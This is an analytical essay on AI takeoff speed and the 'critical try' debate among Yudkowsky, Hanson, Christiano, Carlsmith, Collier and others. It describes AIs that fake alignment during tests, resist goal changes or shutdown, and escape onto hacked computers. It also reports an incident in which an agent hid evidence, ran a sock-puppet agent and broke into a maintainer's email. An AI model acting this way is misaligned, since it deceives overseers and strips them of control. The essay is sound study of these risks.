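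He thought something similar would happen to an AI whose programmers taught it to value human happiness by showing it smiling faces and other signs of happiness. Bill Hibbard had proposed such a scheme in 2001. While the AI was weaker than its programmers, it might be able to produce smiles only by doing what people asked of it. After building its own nanotechnology, it might satisfy the same goal by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, an option it never had during the tests. Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank network doesn't hold for reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general. He also revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would teach the AI what counts as happiness.

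In a comment under "Friendly Projects vs. Products", Hanson asked for more explanation of why testing and monitoring AIs as they passed through near-human levels, slowing down as needed, would reveal "nothing useful" about their later values. Hanson and Yudkowsky print no answer to this comment. A few days later, Yudkowsky wrote only that testing was not enough to guarantee that an AI had the right values. This is a weaker claim than the one Hanson asked about, since a test can be informative without providing a guarantee.

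How much this difference matters depends on how exact an AI's values have to be. Yudkowsky had told Hanson that a single missing or distorted value could lead to dystopia instead of utopia. If so, tests that catch 99 errors out of 100 may still leave a fatal one. Hanson's tests would be worth much more if an AI with roughly the right values would be good enough, or would at least let people keep correcting it. Neither pursued this question in the exchange.

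Slowing down could also improve the tests. If each AI is only a little more capable than the last, its situation should differ less from the one in which developers tested its predecessor. Yudkowsky's account in the chapter of how Fermi started his reactor is a good example of this approach, which is somewhat awkward for Yudkowsky. Fermi's team pulled out the last control rod in stages. After the first stage, Fermi correctly predicted where on the chart the radiation would level off. Later that morning, an automatic safety rod dropped into place while the pile was still short of critical. In the afternoon, Fermi had the control rod pulled out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing.

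What Fermi learned from the weak reaction still applied to the strong one because he had a theory from which he could predict what would change at the threshold and roughly where the threshold was. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody can improvise a nuclear reactor. Hanson could have pointed out that testing in small steps worked. Both points seem right, and an AI project would need an equivalent of Fermi's theory. Yudkowsky said he did not yet know how to build a Friendly AI.

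Another problem arises if the AI understands that people are testing it. Yudkowsky and colleagues noted in 2010 that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, because it could not achieve its goals if people destroyed it first. The tank network failed by accident, and a more varied set of photographs would have exposed the flaw. More tests of the same sort might not expose an AI that behaves well because it is being tested, since it has a reason to keep doing so until people can no longer stop it. Such an AI could wait for years, so this argument doesn't require a fast takeoff. Researchers now have general AI on which to check these ideas, which neither man had in 2008.

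### Goals that drift and then freeze

*What I Think, If Not Why*, a post of 11 December 2008, lists Yudkowsky's positions without defending them. One is an account of how an AI's goals would go permanently wrong. Researchers with only shallow insight build an AI that becomes able to improve itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable overall, but some may also alter its values. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its values, and from then on they stay fixed.

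An AI's goals could freeze without anyone programming it to protect them. Yudkowsky and colleagues explained this with the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill them. They argued that most goals would similarly give an AI a reason to keep them, provided that it could correctly predict what a change to itself would do. An early AI can't predict this well, so its goals drift until a later version can, and that version keeps whatever goals it has by then.

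Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to be able to make a billion changes to itself in sequence without altering its values. He did not think testing could achieve this, because the risk compounds with each change. If each change independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that they survive a billion changes is (1 − 10^−6)^(10^9), or about e^(−1,000), which is effectively zero. With a one-in-a-billion chance per change, they survive about 37% of the time. For a 99% chance of survival, the risk per change must be about one in a hundred billion, which is too low to establish by trying out changes and watching what happens.

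In the draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) therefore looked to how engineers check computer chips. A chip might have 155 million transistors, and its makers can't patch it after they sell it, so they use software to help prove that the design is correct. A formal proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten. He suggested that an AI might check changes to its own code in a similar way, but he did not work the idea out.

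The 2010 paper also distinguishes failed tactics from changes that corrupt an AI's goals. When a tactic fails, the AI can revise its picture of the world and try again, so nobody has to prove in advance that its tactics will succeed. But if a change corrupts its goals, the AI will judge any later repair by those corrupted goals and will probably see no reason to make it.

A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* asked why an AI's values would freeze, and whether it was because the AI would no longer have competition. If so, the commenter suggested, people might plan for many competing AIs that never merged into one. On Yudkowsky's account, though, the values would freeze because the AI has an interest in keeping its goals, with or without rivals. Competition might still push it to change, but perhaps not in a direction that people would like.

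Even if an AI won't change its own goals, its programmers might still be able to change them. A mistake in those goals is irreversible only if the AI can also stop the programmers from fixing it. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky supposed that programmers could alter a developing AI's code without its consent, but he thought they surely couldn't do this to a superhuman AI, which might resist and would probably win.

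Once we include that premise, the drift is no longer essential. An AI that had the wrong goals from the beginning would have the same reason and power to protect them. Self-improvement adds another way for the goals to go wrong, possibly after the AI has passed every test.

A slower takeoff would keep the programmers in charge for longer. But Yudkowsky noted that they might not control the pace once the AI could improve itself. A Friendly AI might choose to improve at a slower, more manageable pace, while one with the wrong goals might improve as fast as it could. Hanson's proposal to slow development when necessary is therefore most useful before the AI can improve itself, because afterward the developers might be able to slow only the AIs that cooperate.

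### If the takeoff takes two years

Yudkowsky's remark that his argument would survive a two-year takeoff comes from the same list in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He placed two years at 10^17 on the scale of processor steps he used for the soft-takeoff keyhole. A processor running at two billion steps a second completes about 1.2 × 10^15 steps in a week, 1.3 × 10^17 in two years and 6 × 10^18 in a century, so his figures are right to the nearest power of ten.

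On a logarithmic scale, two years is about halfway between a week and a century, and even a week is a very long time for a computer. If thinking speed decides the outcome, it hardly matters whether the takeoff lasts a week or two years.

The length of the takeoff matters a great deal to people, however. If a correction takes six months, a week isn't long enough for them even to understand what has gone wrong, but two years would allow four corrections in a row. The number of operations measures the AI's opportunities, not people's time to react, which grew about a hundredfold when Yudkowsky relaxed his forecast.

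This is why Hanson could answer that the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that the takeoff would be local and the project could keep its secret. That reply depends on nobody outside the project finding out, and doesn't show that there would be no time.

Secrecy would hide an AI from rivals and governments, but its builders would still have two years to watch it, test it and perhaps change it. They would have no second chance only if their tests misled them or the AI could stop them from acting on what they learned. Yudkowsky had arguments for both possibilities, but neither argument depends much on how long the takeoff lasts. So with a two-year takeoff, his case that the builders would get no second chance already rested mainly on premises that don't involve speed, although he and Hanson went on discussing speed and locality.

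One reader commenting on *What I Think, If Not Why* thought that a longer takeoff would give another AI more time to begin its own takeoff elsewhere, however good the security was. Another defended Yudkowsky, arguing that if growth kept speeding up, the AI would spend most of the two years looking like ELIZA, a crude early chatbot. It would then briefly be a charming novelty in the news before it was too late. People might not recognise the danger without hindsight, gather the political will to act, or be able to stop others from rebuilding what they had destroyed. A further comment suggested that people would want to keep a visible AI because it would be useful to them.

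We can put rough numbers on the reader's defence. Suppose the AI becomes a million times more capable over two years, at a steady exponential rate. Its ability doubles about every 36 days, and halfway through it has reached only a thousandth of its final level. If people take alarm when it reaches a hundredth, they have about eight months left. If they wait until it reaches a tenth, they have about four months, which is less time than one correction takes. If the growth rate itself rose, they would have even less. So only people who notice very early, or who know in advance what to look for, would have Hanson's year.

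Yudkowsky thought that a takeoff shared among many AIs would also leave humans behind, and he could have replied with that. But in this exchange he defended the claim that takeoff would be local.

### What each link depends on

Each of the four links can fail separately, and they apply at different times. The claim about testing concerns failures while the AI is still weak. People survive those failures, but may learn too little from them. The other three links concern what happens once the AI is dangerous.

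In the table, a link needs a property if it would collapse without it.

| Link | Speed | Locality | Recursion | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People have no time to react | Needed | Not needed | Not needed, though it is the main reason to expect speed | A correction time longer than the takeoff |
| Nobody outside can stop the AI | Helps, but secrecy can replace it | Needed in the 2008 version | Not needed | An AI that stays hidden until it is stronger than everyone else |
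| Tests on weak AIs don't carry over | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, though it can change the goals after a test | New options for the strong AI, or an AI that hides its goals |
| Nobody can change the AI's goals | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for the drift, but not for the resistance | An AI with the power to resist its programmers |

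## The gradualist objection and the reply that power, not speed, sets the critical try

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter allowed that a society could learn by trial and error if intelligence grew without sharp jumps. People who expect gradual progress have since turned that exception into an objection to his main conclusion. In outline, they argue that:

1. Each AI will be only slightly more capable than the one before.
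2. A slightly more capable AI can do only slightly more harm, so people will survive the first serious failures.
3. What developers learn from those failures will mostly hold for the next AI, because it will be so similar.
4. Developers will have time to use what they learn, and will use it.

If all this is right, developers can solve alignment by fixing each fault as it appears. Clara Collier's 2025 review relies on a version of this argument.

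Only the first premise is about continuity, and there is a decent general reason to accept it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that most technologies combine many small inventions and work fairly well without some of them. A project that will produce something good in a year can usually produce something slightly worse a month sooner. The arquebus, a fifteenth-century gun that preceded muskets and rifles, was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate. Nuclear weapons are an exception because a fission chain reaction requires several breakthroughs to happen at all. AI could also be an exception, but there would have to be a similar reason, since companies can make money from slightly worse AI in the meantime.

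### What *Superintelligence* assumes

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most detailed early case for AI risk in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found that Bostrom's case depends on a discontinuity in one system's abilities. According to Adamczewski, Bostrom needs this assumption for three claims:

- A single AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to take over the world against all opposition.
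- People can't solve alignment by trial and error.
- An AI is likely to make a "treacherous turn", in which it behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it can win.

One reader who summarised the analysis explained how gradual progress would undermine these claims. An AI can't be far stronger than every other AI unless it jumps ahead of them. Without a jump, people should see weaker AIs hide their goals badly, or try to deceive humans and fail.

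The claim about deception is less certain than the claim about relative strength. An AI that expects to fail has a reason not to try, as Yudkowsky and his colleagues noted in 2010, so gradual progress exposes deceptive AIs only if some of them try too early. Some probably would, because weaker AIs may be bad at judging their own chances, but this is a guess and doesn't follow from progress being gradual.

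Adamczewski also described newer arguments, mainly from Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace, that don't depend on a discontinuity. According to these arguments, if AIs spread through the economy before anyone has solved alignment, human values will gradually lose their influence over the future. Adamczewski thought these arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's and found it unclear whether Christiano and Grace considered the outcome an existential catastrophe.

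The reader who summarised the analysis also asked why people wouldn't fix the problem while the AIs were still weak, but wasn't satisfied with the optimistic answer. Developers might see that an AI's goals were wrong and not know how to correct them. They might also keep using the AI because it was "aligned enough" to be useful at that level of ability. Another reader imagined decades of worsening accidents and bitter political disagreement, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that more intelligent systems would help with alignment. That reader was confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, but was less sure about anything faster.

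In both stories progress is continuous and people survive the early failures. The trouble is that they can't fix what they find, or don't.

### Garfinkel on small failures

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why he expected early failures to be informative (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). He described AI systems gradually taking over more tasks, while individual systems became more general, worked over longer periods and needed less supervision. The first AI able to do everything a person can would then arrive in a world already full of systems that beat people at most things.

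Garfinkel thought this would let people see the changes coming and give them time to build institutions to deal with them. They would also see mild versions of any safety problem before extreme ones. If AI systems tend to deceive their designers, some fairly competent system should do so without destroying the world. People should have noticed any fundamental fault by the time advanced AIs were at work throughout the economy and in government.

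Garfinkel himself compared the problem to climate change. People are much better off knowing about it decades ahead than waking up one day to a different climate, but he acknowledged that they still aren't dealing with it adequately. So the example supports his claim that people would notice a gradual problem, but counts somewhat against the assumption that they would act in time. Garfinkel still supported more work on AI safety, but he complained that people were spending millions of dollars and changing careers because of arguments that few sceptics had examined closely.

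### What Christiano meant by "slow"

In 2018 Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, since 1.19^4 ≈ 2, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even the "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also quotes Christiano's prediction that AI able to produce growth of about 50% a year would come before AI able to produce 100%, probably by years.

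His definition leaves people some time, but most of it comes early. Suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and that a correction again takes six months. People can then make eight corrections in a row during the four-year doubling, four during the two-year one, two during the one-year one and one during the six-month one, for a total of fifteen in seven and a half years. The next doubling takes three months, which isn't long enough for even one correction. If an AI strong enough to overpower humanity appears during the four-year doubling, at least seven of the fifteen corrections come too late.

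In a 2016 essay, which *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) revisits, Christiano considered the possibility that developers would build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought they wouldn't know how to align it, and that building it wouldn't necessarily teach them anything that made the problem easier. A gradualist can therefore accept that AI improves in small steps and still doubt that developers will learn how to align it along the way.

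### A gradualist's alarm in 2026

Ten years later, Christiano was much more worried about the near future. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as someone who has long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

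In November Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. He began by saying that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later he said in a podcast interview that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

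These figures aren't all comparable. The coin flip is conditional on nobody slowing down, while the September estimates were meant to take everything into account. Even so, his estimate for the coming year rose a good deal in about ten weeks. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He also cited a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, about Anthropic's rate of progress.

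Christiano blamed two things in his September statement. One was the automation of AI research, which he thought might start an intelligence explosion despite diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade or so. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him calling automated AI development his main worry for the very short term.

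The other cause was that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for scoring as highly as possible. An agent trained like this might learn to seek power, resist control and hide what it has done whenever that raises its score. In Toronto, Christiano gave an example from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Field, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user of the software and argued for the change, and broke into the maintainer's email.

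That incident also fits what gradualists predicted, which was that an AI of moderate ability would fail visibly and everyone would survive. Christiano worried about what would come next. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better grading and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He also doubted that developers would slow down enough. He said their security is so weak that if one of them held back a powerful AI, someone might steal it or the methods for building it.

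Christiano's alarm is therefore only partly a concession to Yudkowsky. He thinks a rapid intelligence explosion would make alignment technically harder and leave less time for it, so speed matters a great deal in his argument. In the interview he also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. World output is growing nowhere near 19% a year, the rate at which it would double in four years. If superintelligence arrived that soon and the economy then began doubling every year, the takeoff would count as fast by his own 2018 definition, even if AI capabilities never jumped suddenly.

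Other researchers have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research funding agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. These forecasts, like Christiano's, don't settle whether researchers can learn enough from early failures.

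### Defining the critical try by what an AI can do

Yudkowsky was still arguing with Christiano about takeoff speeds in late 2021, but in other discussions that year he described the danger as depending on an AI's level of ability. In September 2021 another participant summarised his view as the claim that an AI close enough to general intelligence is bound to improve itself catastrophically. Yudkowsky said this was very probably true of any AI that got "high enough", unless its makers had got it to accept correction. He thought this level was not far above human ability and might be below it. His example was a version of the mathematician John von Neumann who could think at high speed, read his own source code and experiment on copies of himself.

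The danger in this example still comes from a runaway after the threshold. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky defined the threshold without requiring a runaway. The first critical try is the first time that people operate an AI at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, where an unaligned AI would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. His examples include an AI that is intelligent enough to do one of the following:

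- build a nanosystem, which people have authorised it to do;
- get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to put together the ingredients for a nanosystem;
- get onto the internet without permission and build a more intelligent AI on computers it has hacked;
- manipulate people as if they were machinery, given any two-way means of communicating with them;
- improve itself until it can pay someone in this way or manipulate people.

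Yudkowsky doesn't mention speed in the definition or any of the examples. An AI that could manipulate people into giving it power would be just as dangerous if developers had spent fifty years building up to it.

But two of the examples involve self-improvement, and in those speed still matters. Suppose an AI escapes onto hacked computers and needs ten years to build a more intelligent successor. People then have ten years to find the computers and switch them off, but if it needs only a day, they probably have no chance. So whether the AI was already at a "dangerous" level when it escaped depends partly on how long it takes to build the successor. The definition is independent of speed only for an AI that can already win with its current abilities.

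For an AI like that, the reply is that gradualists wrongly assume a slightly more capable AI can do only slightly more harm. A model of combat that the engineer F. W. Lanchester published in 1916 shows how this assumption can fail. Each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the size of the other side, so the difference between the squares of their sizes stays constant. If 49 soldiers fight 50 equally good ones to the end, all 49 die and √(50² − 49²), or about 10, of their opponents survive. If the smaller side instead starts with 51 soldiers, about 4% more, it wins with √(51² − 50²), or about 10, left. Real conflicts are much less tidy, but a small increase in capability can clearly change the outcome of a conflict completely.

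### Carlsmith's version

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to make the idea more precise in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He places the first critical try at the first point, if there is one, when AI has a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. In the standard case, this means a single AI could kill or disempower everyone if it chose to, though he also considers groups of AIs. He chose this point because people's safety from a takeover then starts to depend on the AI's goals. Before it, even an AI with terrible goals would fail to take over.

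Under this definition, developers may not know when they have reached the critical point, and getting past it once isn't enough, because the next AI may be stronger and could also take over. But reaching it isn't inevitable, because the advantage depends on the rest of the world as well as on the AI. Carlsmith thinks people should try to stop any single AI from having that advantage, by keeping power widely distributed and improving their defences. He says this would be difficult if an AI could gain power very quickly by copying or improving itself. So speed also affects whether a critical try happens at all.

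Carlsmith adds that there may be no exact moment when an AI gains the advantage. Any takeover attempt has some probability of success, and that probability may rise from one AI to the next. Suppose four successive AIs would succeed with probabilities of 1%, 10%, 50% and 99%. If they all want power and each tries as soon as it exists, the first attempt will almost certainly fail, and people will learn that their AIs are dangerous. If each AI instead waits until it has at least a 90% chance, the first attempt will come from the fourth AI and almost certainly succeed, so people will get no warning even though progress was gradual.

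He spends much of his essay arguing that little follows from calling something a critical try. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because someone who wrongly assumes that it contains no deadly poison won't get to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because the assumption is almost certainly true. The same goes for a small scientific experiment near a supervolcano if existing evidence makes it very unlikely to set off an eruption. People can't learn from the final failure in any existential risk, but a critical try is worrying only if failure is reasonably likely.

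He also points out that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, usually by working on similar problems with lower stakes until they are confident enough to attempt the real thing. With AI, people can study failures that fall short of catastrophe, including any takeover attempts they catch. He thinks a core part of the worry about critical tries is that this method won't work for AI. That claim is separate from the claim that people must get the critical try right, and it needs its own argument.

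Success can also depend on facts outside the developers' control, although the phrase "get it right" suggests that it depends entirely on their skill. Developers might think there is a 10% chance that an AI is "scheming", meaning that it pretends to be aligned in order to get power later. If their training methods in fact never produce scheming, they would be safe without having solved anything. Carlsmith compares this to a version of the first nuclear test in which the physicist Hans Bethe was less certain of his calculation that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Running the test more carefully would not have changed whether the atmosphere could burn. Carlsmith still thinks it would be extremely frightening to go ahead with that uncertainty.

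### Whether the definition makes the claim empty

One commenter on the essay objected that if AI kills everyone, there will have been some moment when this became inevitable, but saying so adds no information. Yudkowsky's wording is open to this objection. He defines a dangerous level as one where an unaligned AI kills everyone, so it is true by definition that nobody gets to retry after such a failure. That would be equally true if alignment were easy and the chance of failure were one in a billion.

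But the wider argument also assumes that somebody will build an AI able to overpower humanity, and that the rest of the world won't stay strong enough to contain it. Either assumption could be false, in which case there would be no critical try in the standard sense.

Developers can also use the definition to work out when they need evidence about an AI's goals. If an AI could not take over even if it tried, they can release it and fix problems as they appear, just as a carmaker can recall a car after hearing about accidents caused by faulty brakes. They need good evidence about an AI's goals before running one that could take over. Anyone who plans only to release AIs and fix problems afterwards has to explain what happens once an AI has that ability.

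Another commenter thought the definition was too narrow, because people might start a process they can't or won't stop, and so lose control even if no AI or group of AIs could ever seize it. This commenter distinguished between being unable to learn enough from safer cases and failing to learn enough from them, and expected people to fail without a huge effort. Christiano similarly worried that companies would find it too costly to slow down. On this view, people may get no second chance either because the AI is too powerful or because they waste the chances they have.

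### First try or last try

Critics have also objected to the word "first" in the claim that alignment must work on the first try. If the claim means that people must align the first general AI or die, critics think it is wrong, since fairly general AIs already exist and are far too weak to disempower humanity. If it means that nobody can withdraw AI once it is everywhere, it may be right, but the same is true of electricity and the internet. If it means that people must align the last AI they build before they lose control, critics say this should be called a last try, because it would come after many others that had given people evidence about how hard alignment is. AIs would probably also have done much of the research behind that last AI, so the try might not be humanity's.

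The choice of words here doesn't matter very much. The AI in question would be both the first dangerous one and the latest in a long series, and it would be the last only if it went wrong. Similarly, Apollo 11 was the first attempt to land people on the Moon, and it succeeded, but two months earlier the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 16 kilometres of the surface.

The critics' more important point is that many tries come before the critical one. Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn from weaker systems, so the question is how similar the rehearsals are to the real event. Apollo 10 rehearsed nearly all of the Moon landing except the final descent, and the Moon's gravity was the same when Apollo 11 landed. But nobody has tested what an AI does when it really could take over. Developers can't rehearse that under real conditions, because the rehearsal would itself be the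 critical try. They can only imitate the situation, or study weaker AIs and extrapolate. Developers have this problem whether the critical try is called the first or the last, and neither name shows that the imitations will be misleading.

### How likely the critical try is to fail

If anyone builds an AI that can disempower humanity, there will be a first time such an AI runs, however long the takeoff lasts and whether or not progress is continuous. This does not establish how likely that critical try is to fail.

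*AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's site, lists problems that Yudkowsky thinks "we are not on course to solve in practice in time". In most of it he tries to show why people will probably fail, and the critical try is frightening only if he is right.

Some arguments about that probability have little to do with speed. People who expect failure often argue that most possible goals for a powerful AI would be disastrous for humans. Garfinkel, in the interview with Lempel and colleagues, replied that counting possibilities is a poor way to predict a technology. Most combinations of open and closed aeroplane windows include at least one open window, but nobody expects aeroplanes to fly that way, because engineers don't choose combinations at random. He also noted that developers can already train AI to do tasks nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising faces. If these arguments are right, the critical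 try would be less dangerous even in a fast takeoff. They wouldn't help much if training reliably produced AIs that only appeared to have the right goals.

Speed and continuity matter because they affect how much people can learn before the critical try. Suppose that the try would certainly fail if people learned nothing beforehand, and that each correction to a weaker AI removes a fixed share, s, of the remaining chance of failure. This share represents how well lessons from weaker AIs transfer to stronger ones. After n corrections, the chance of failure is (1 − s)^n. If each correction takes six months, a one-year takeoff allows two. The series of doublings from four years down to six months allows fifteen, if the critical try comes at the end.

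| Share of the remaining risk that each correction removes | Chance of failure after 2 corrections | Chance of failure after 15 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 4% |
| 10% | 81% | 21% |
| 2% | 96% | 74% |

These shares are invented, and real lessons would not all be equally useful. But more time helps in every row, so Yudkowsky can't treat speed as irrelevant to the chance of failure. How much it helps depends on how well the lessons transfer to the critical try. Fifteen corrections that each remove 2% of the remaining risk leave a higher chance of failure than two that each remove 20%.

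## The 2025 dispute over If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for readers new to debates about AI safety. The "it" of the title is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop companies from racing to build one, partly because humanity "only gets one shot at the real test" of aligning it. Several reviewers who also worry about an AI takeover replied that the book's argument needs a fast takeoff or some other jump in ability, but people at MIRI disagreed.

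### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into two periods, Before and After. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the second, a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that developers must align the AI Before, and that the alignment must still hold After, in conditions where they could never fully test it. This essentially restates Yudkowsky's 2022 definition of the critical try in plainer language.

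Their example is a co-worker called Bob, whom people are considering as dictator of their country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat Bob up and take the job away, so the test is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, a weak AI has no realistic chance of taking over, but a strong one does. Developers could try to simulate that chance, or to read the AI's mind. Either method relies on a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they become more capable, which developers would have checked only on weaker AIs.

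Theories about complicated systems often fail the first time someone relies on them in new conditions. The book compares alignment to computer security and to building space probes and nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt when they have reliable tools and a theory that predicts well, but they think AI researchers have neither.

None of this concerns speed, which the book barely discusses. Collier counts two sentences on fast takeoff, both in the introduction. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, wrote in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the authors left the subject out because it "isn't particularly relevant". They do think a jump is plausible, and they write in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, another page of the supplement, that the AI in their fictional scenario could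 easily have gone straight to superintelligence. They chose an especially slow story because a faster one would have seemed less believable.

### One asteroid

Collier thinks the one-shot argument depends on an unstated premise that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn much from them. She says most researchers expect enough continuity for present work to be useful. AI has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the abilities of a village idiot to those of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years in between.

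Some of Collier's critics accept that last point. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who thought she had misunderstood the book but agreed that Yudkowsky's prediction was "quite wrong". Ladish added that AIs in this range might help with alignment research. Mowshowitz calls the extra time a major source of hope but expects it to last years, not decades.

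In the first version of her review, Collier said the missing premise was an intelligence explosion and called it "load-bearing for everything that follows". Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He argued that most of the book's main claims hold however fast AI progresses, including that developers don't know how to give an AI the values they want and that almost any goal would give a capable AI a reason to seek power. He also pointed out that continuous progress can be fast. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years, extends existing trends and arrives at an intelligence explosion that kills everyone.

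Harms then compared a superintelligence to an asteroid on course to hit Earth, found so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. People already have spacecraft and know a great deal that would help, but they still get only one attempt because the effects of a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible.

The analogy shows how people can prepare better without getting more attempts. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. That test should make a real deflection more likely to work, but it wouldn't provide a second attempt if the real one missed. Harms agrees that a long period with weaker AIs would help in the same way, and compares it to a video game in which the player fights weak enemies to prepare for the final boss. He objects only to calling this "more than one shot at the goal", since the early fights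 are against easier opponents.

Harms seems right about the counting. But conceding this barely weakens Collier's case, which depends on how much people learn. The asteroid comparison makes that learning look easier than it may be with AI, because a large asteroid obeys the same physics as a small one. An AI could also behave well in tests while waiting for a better opportunity. Harms says the first dangerous AI might be the first to put serious effort into scheming, since weaker AIs have nothing to gain from it. He calls this a hard question and doesn't think his argument depends on the answer.

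Harms also thought Collier had overstated Yudkowsky's view of present research. As Harms understands it, Yudkowsky thinks the work is insufficient, not irrelevant. Current research could be irrelevant only if there were a sharp break between today's AIs and the dangerous ones, but it could be insufficient without such a break, just because alignment is very hard. Bensinger says that giving alchemists ten years instead of one would have made them only slightly more likely to turn lead into gold.

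Collier and Harms also disagreed about the history of the argument. Collier noted that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, and said that his argument at the time relied on the AI's values changing suddenly during takeoff. As Harms remembered it, the main problem had always been that nobody knew how to specify the right values, by hand or by any other method. Yudkowsky did worry early on that an AI's goals would drift during self-improvement, but his conclusion didn't depend on it.

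### How strong an AI has to be

In the comments under Harms's post, Clara Collier withdrew her strong wording about FOOM, but still thought the book's argument needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. She also questioned how an AI would get to the After period at all. Harms had defined "it" as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, but Collier saw no reason to assume that every misaligned superintelligence would have that capability.

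She called taking over the world "a two-place function", meaning that whether an AI could do it depends on the state of the world as well as on the AI. Bioengineering is important in the book's scenario, for example, and the biologists she had asked doubted that an AI could do it without many slow experiments. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity alone. What happens in that range would depend on how people respond, perhaps with help from other AIs.

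A simple model shows the effect of continuity. Suppose an AI can take over once it is more powerful than everyone who would resist it combined. AI's power starts at 1 and doubles every year, and the combined power of those resisting starts at 100.

- If the resistance stays at 100, AI overtakes it in the seventh year.
- If the resistance grows by 50% a year, AI overtakes it after about sixteen years.
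- If the resistance also doubles every year, AI never overtakes it.

Progress is smooth in all three cases. Gradual progress gives people time to strengthen the resistance, which a sudden jump would not. But in the first two cases, there is still a first AI that can win. So Collier has a good objection to the idea that a critical try must come at a fixed level of intelligence, but a weaker one to the claim that, if it came, there would be only one. Carlsmith's definition already allows the level to vary, because it is based on an AI's advantage relative to the rest of the world.

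Another commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Matthew Barnett, doubted that there would be any single "it" to align. He compared AI to genetically enhanced humans who become a little more capable with each generation. They would gradually gain wealth and high positions, and nobody could point to the day someone built "the superhuman". Developers could release imperfect AIs, watch them fail and correct the next ones.

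Another commenter answered that Barnett was rejecting the premise that people will ever run an AI they couldn't contain if it were misaligned. If they do run one, they have to get it right. Barnett's example makes it hard to reject that premise entirely, since he accepts that the enhanced humans could at some point take over by force, though he thinks they probably wouldn't do it that way.

### What changes during Sable's night

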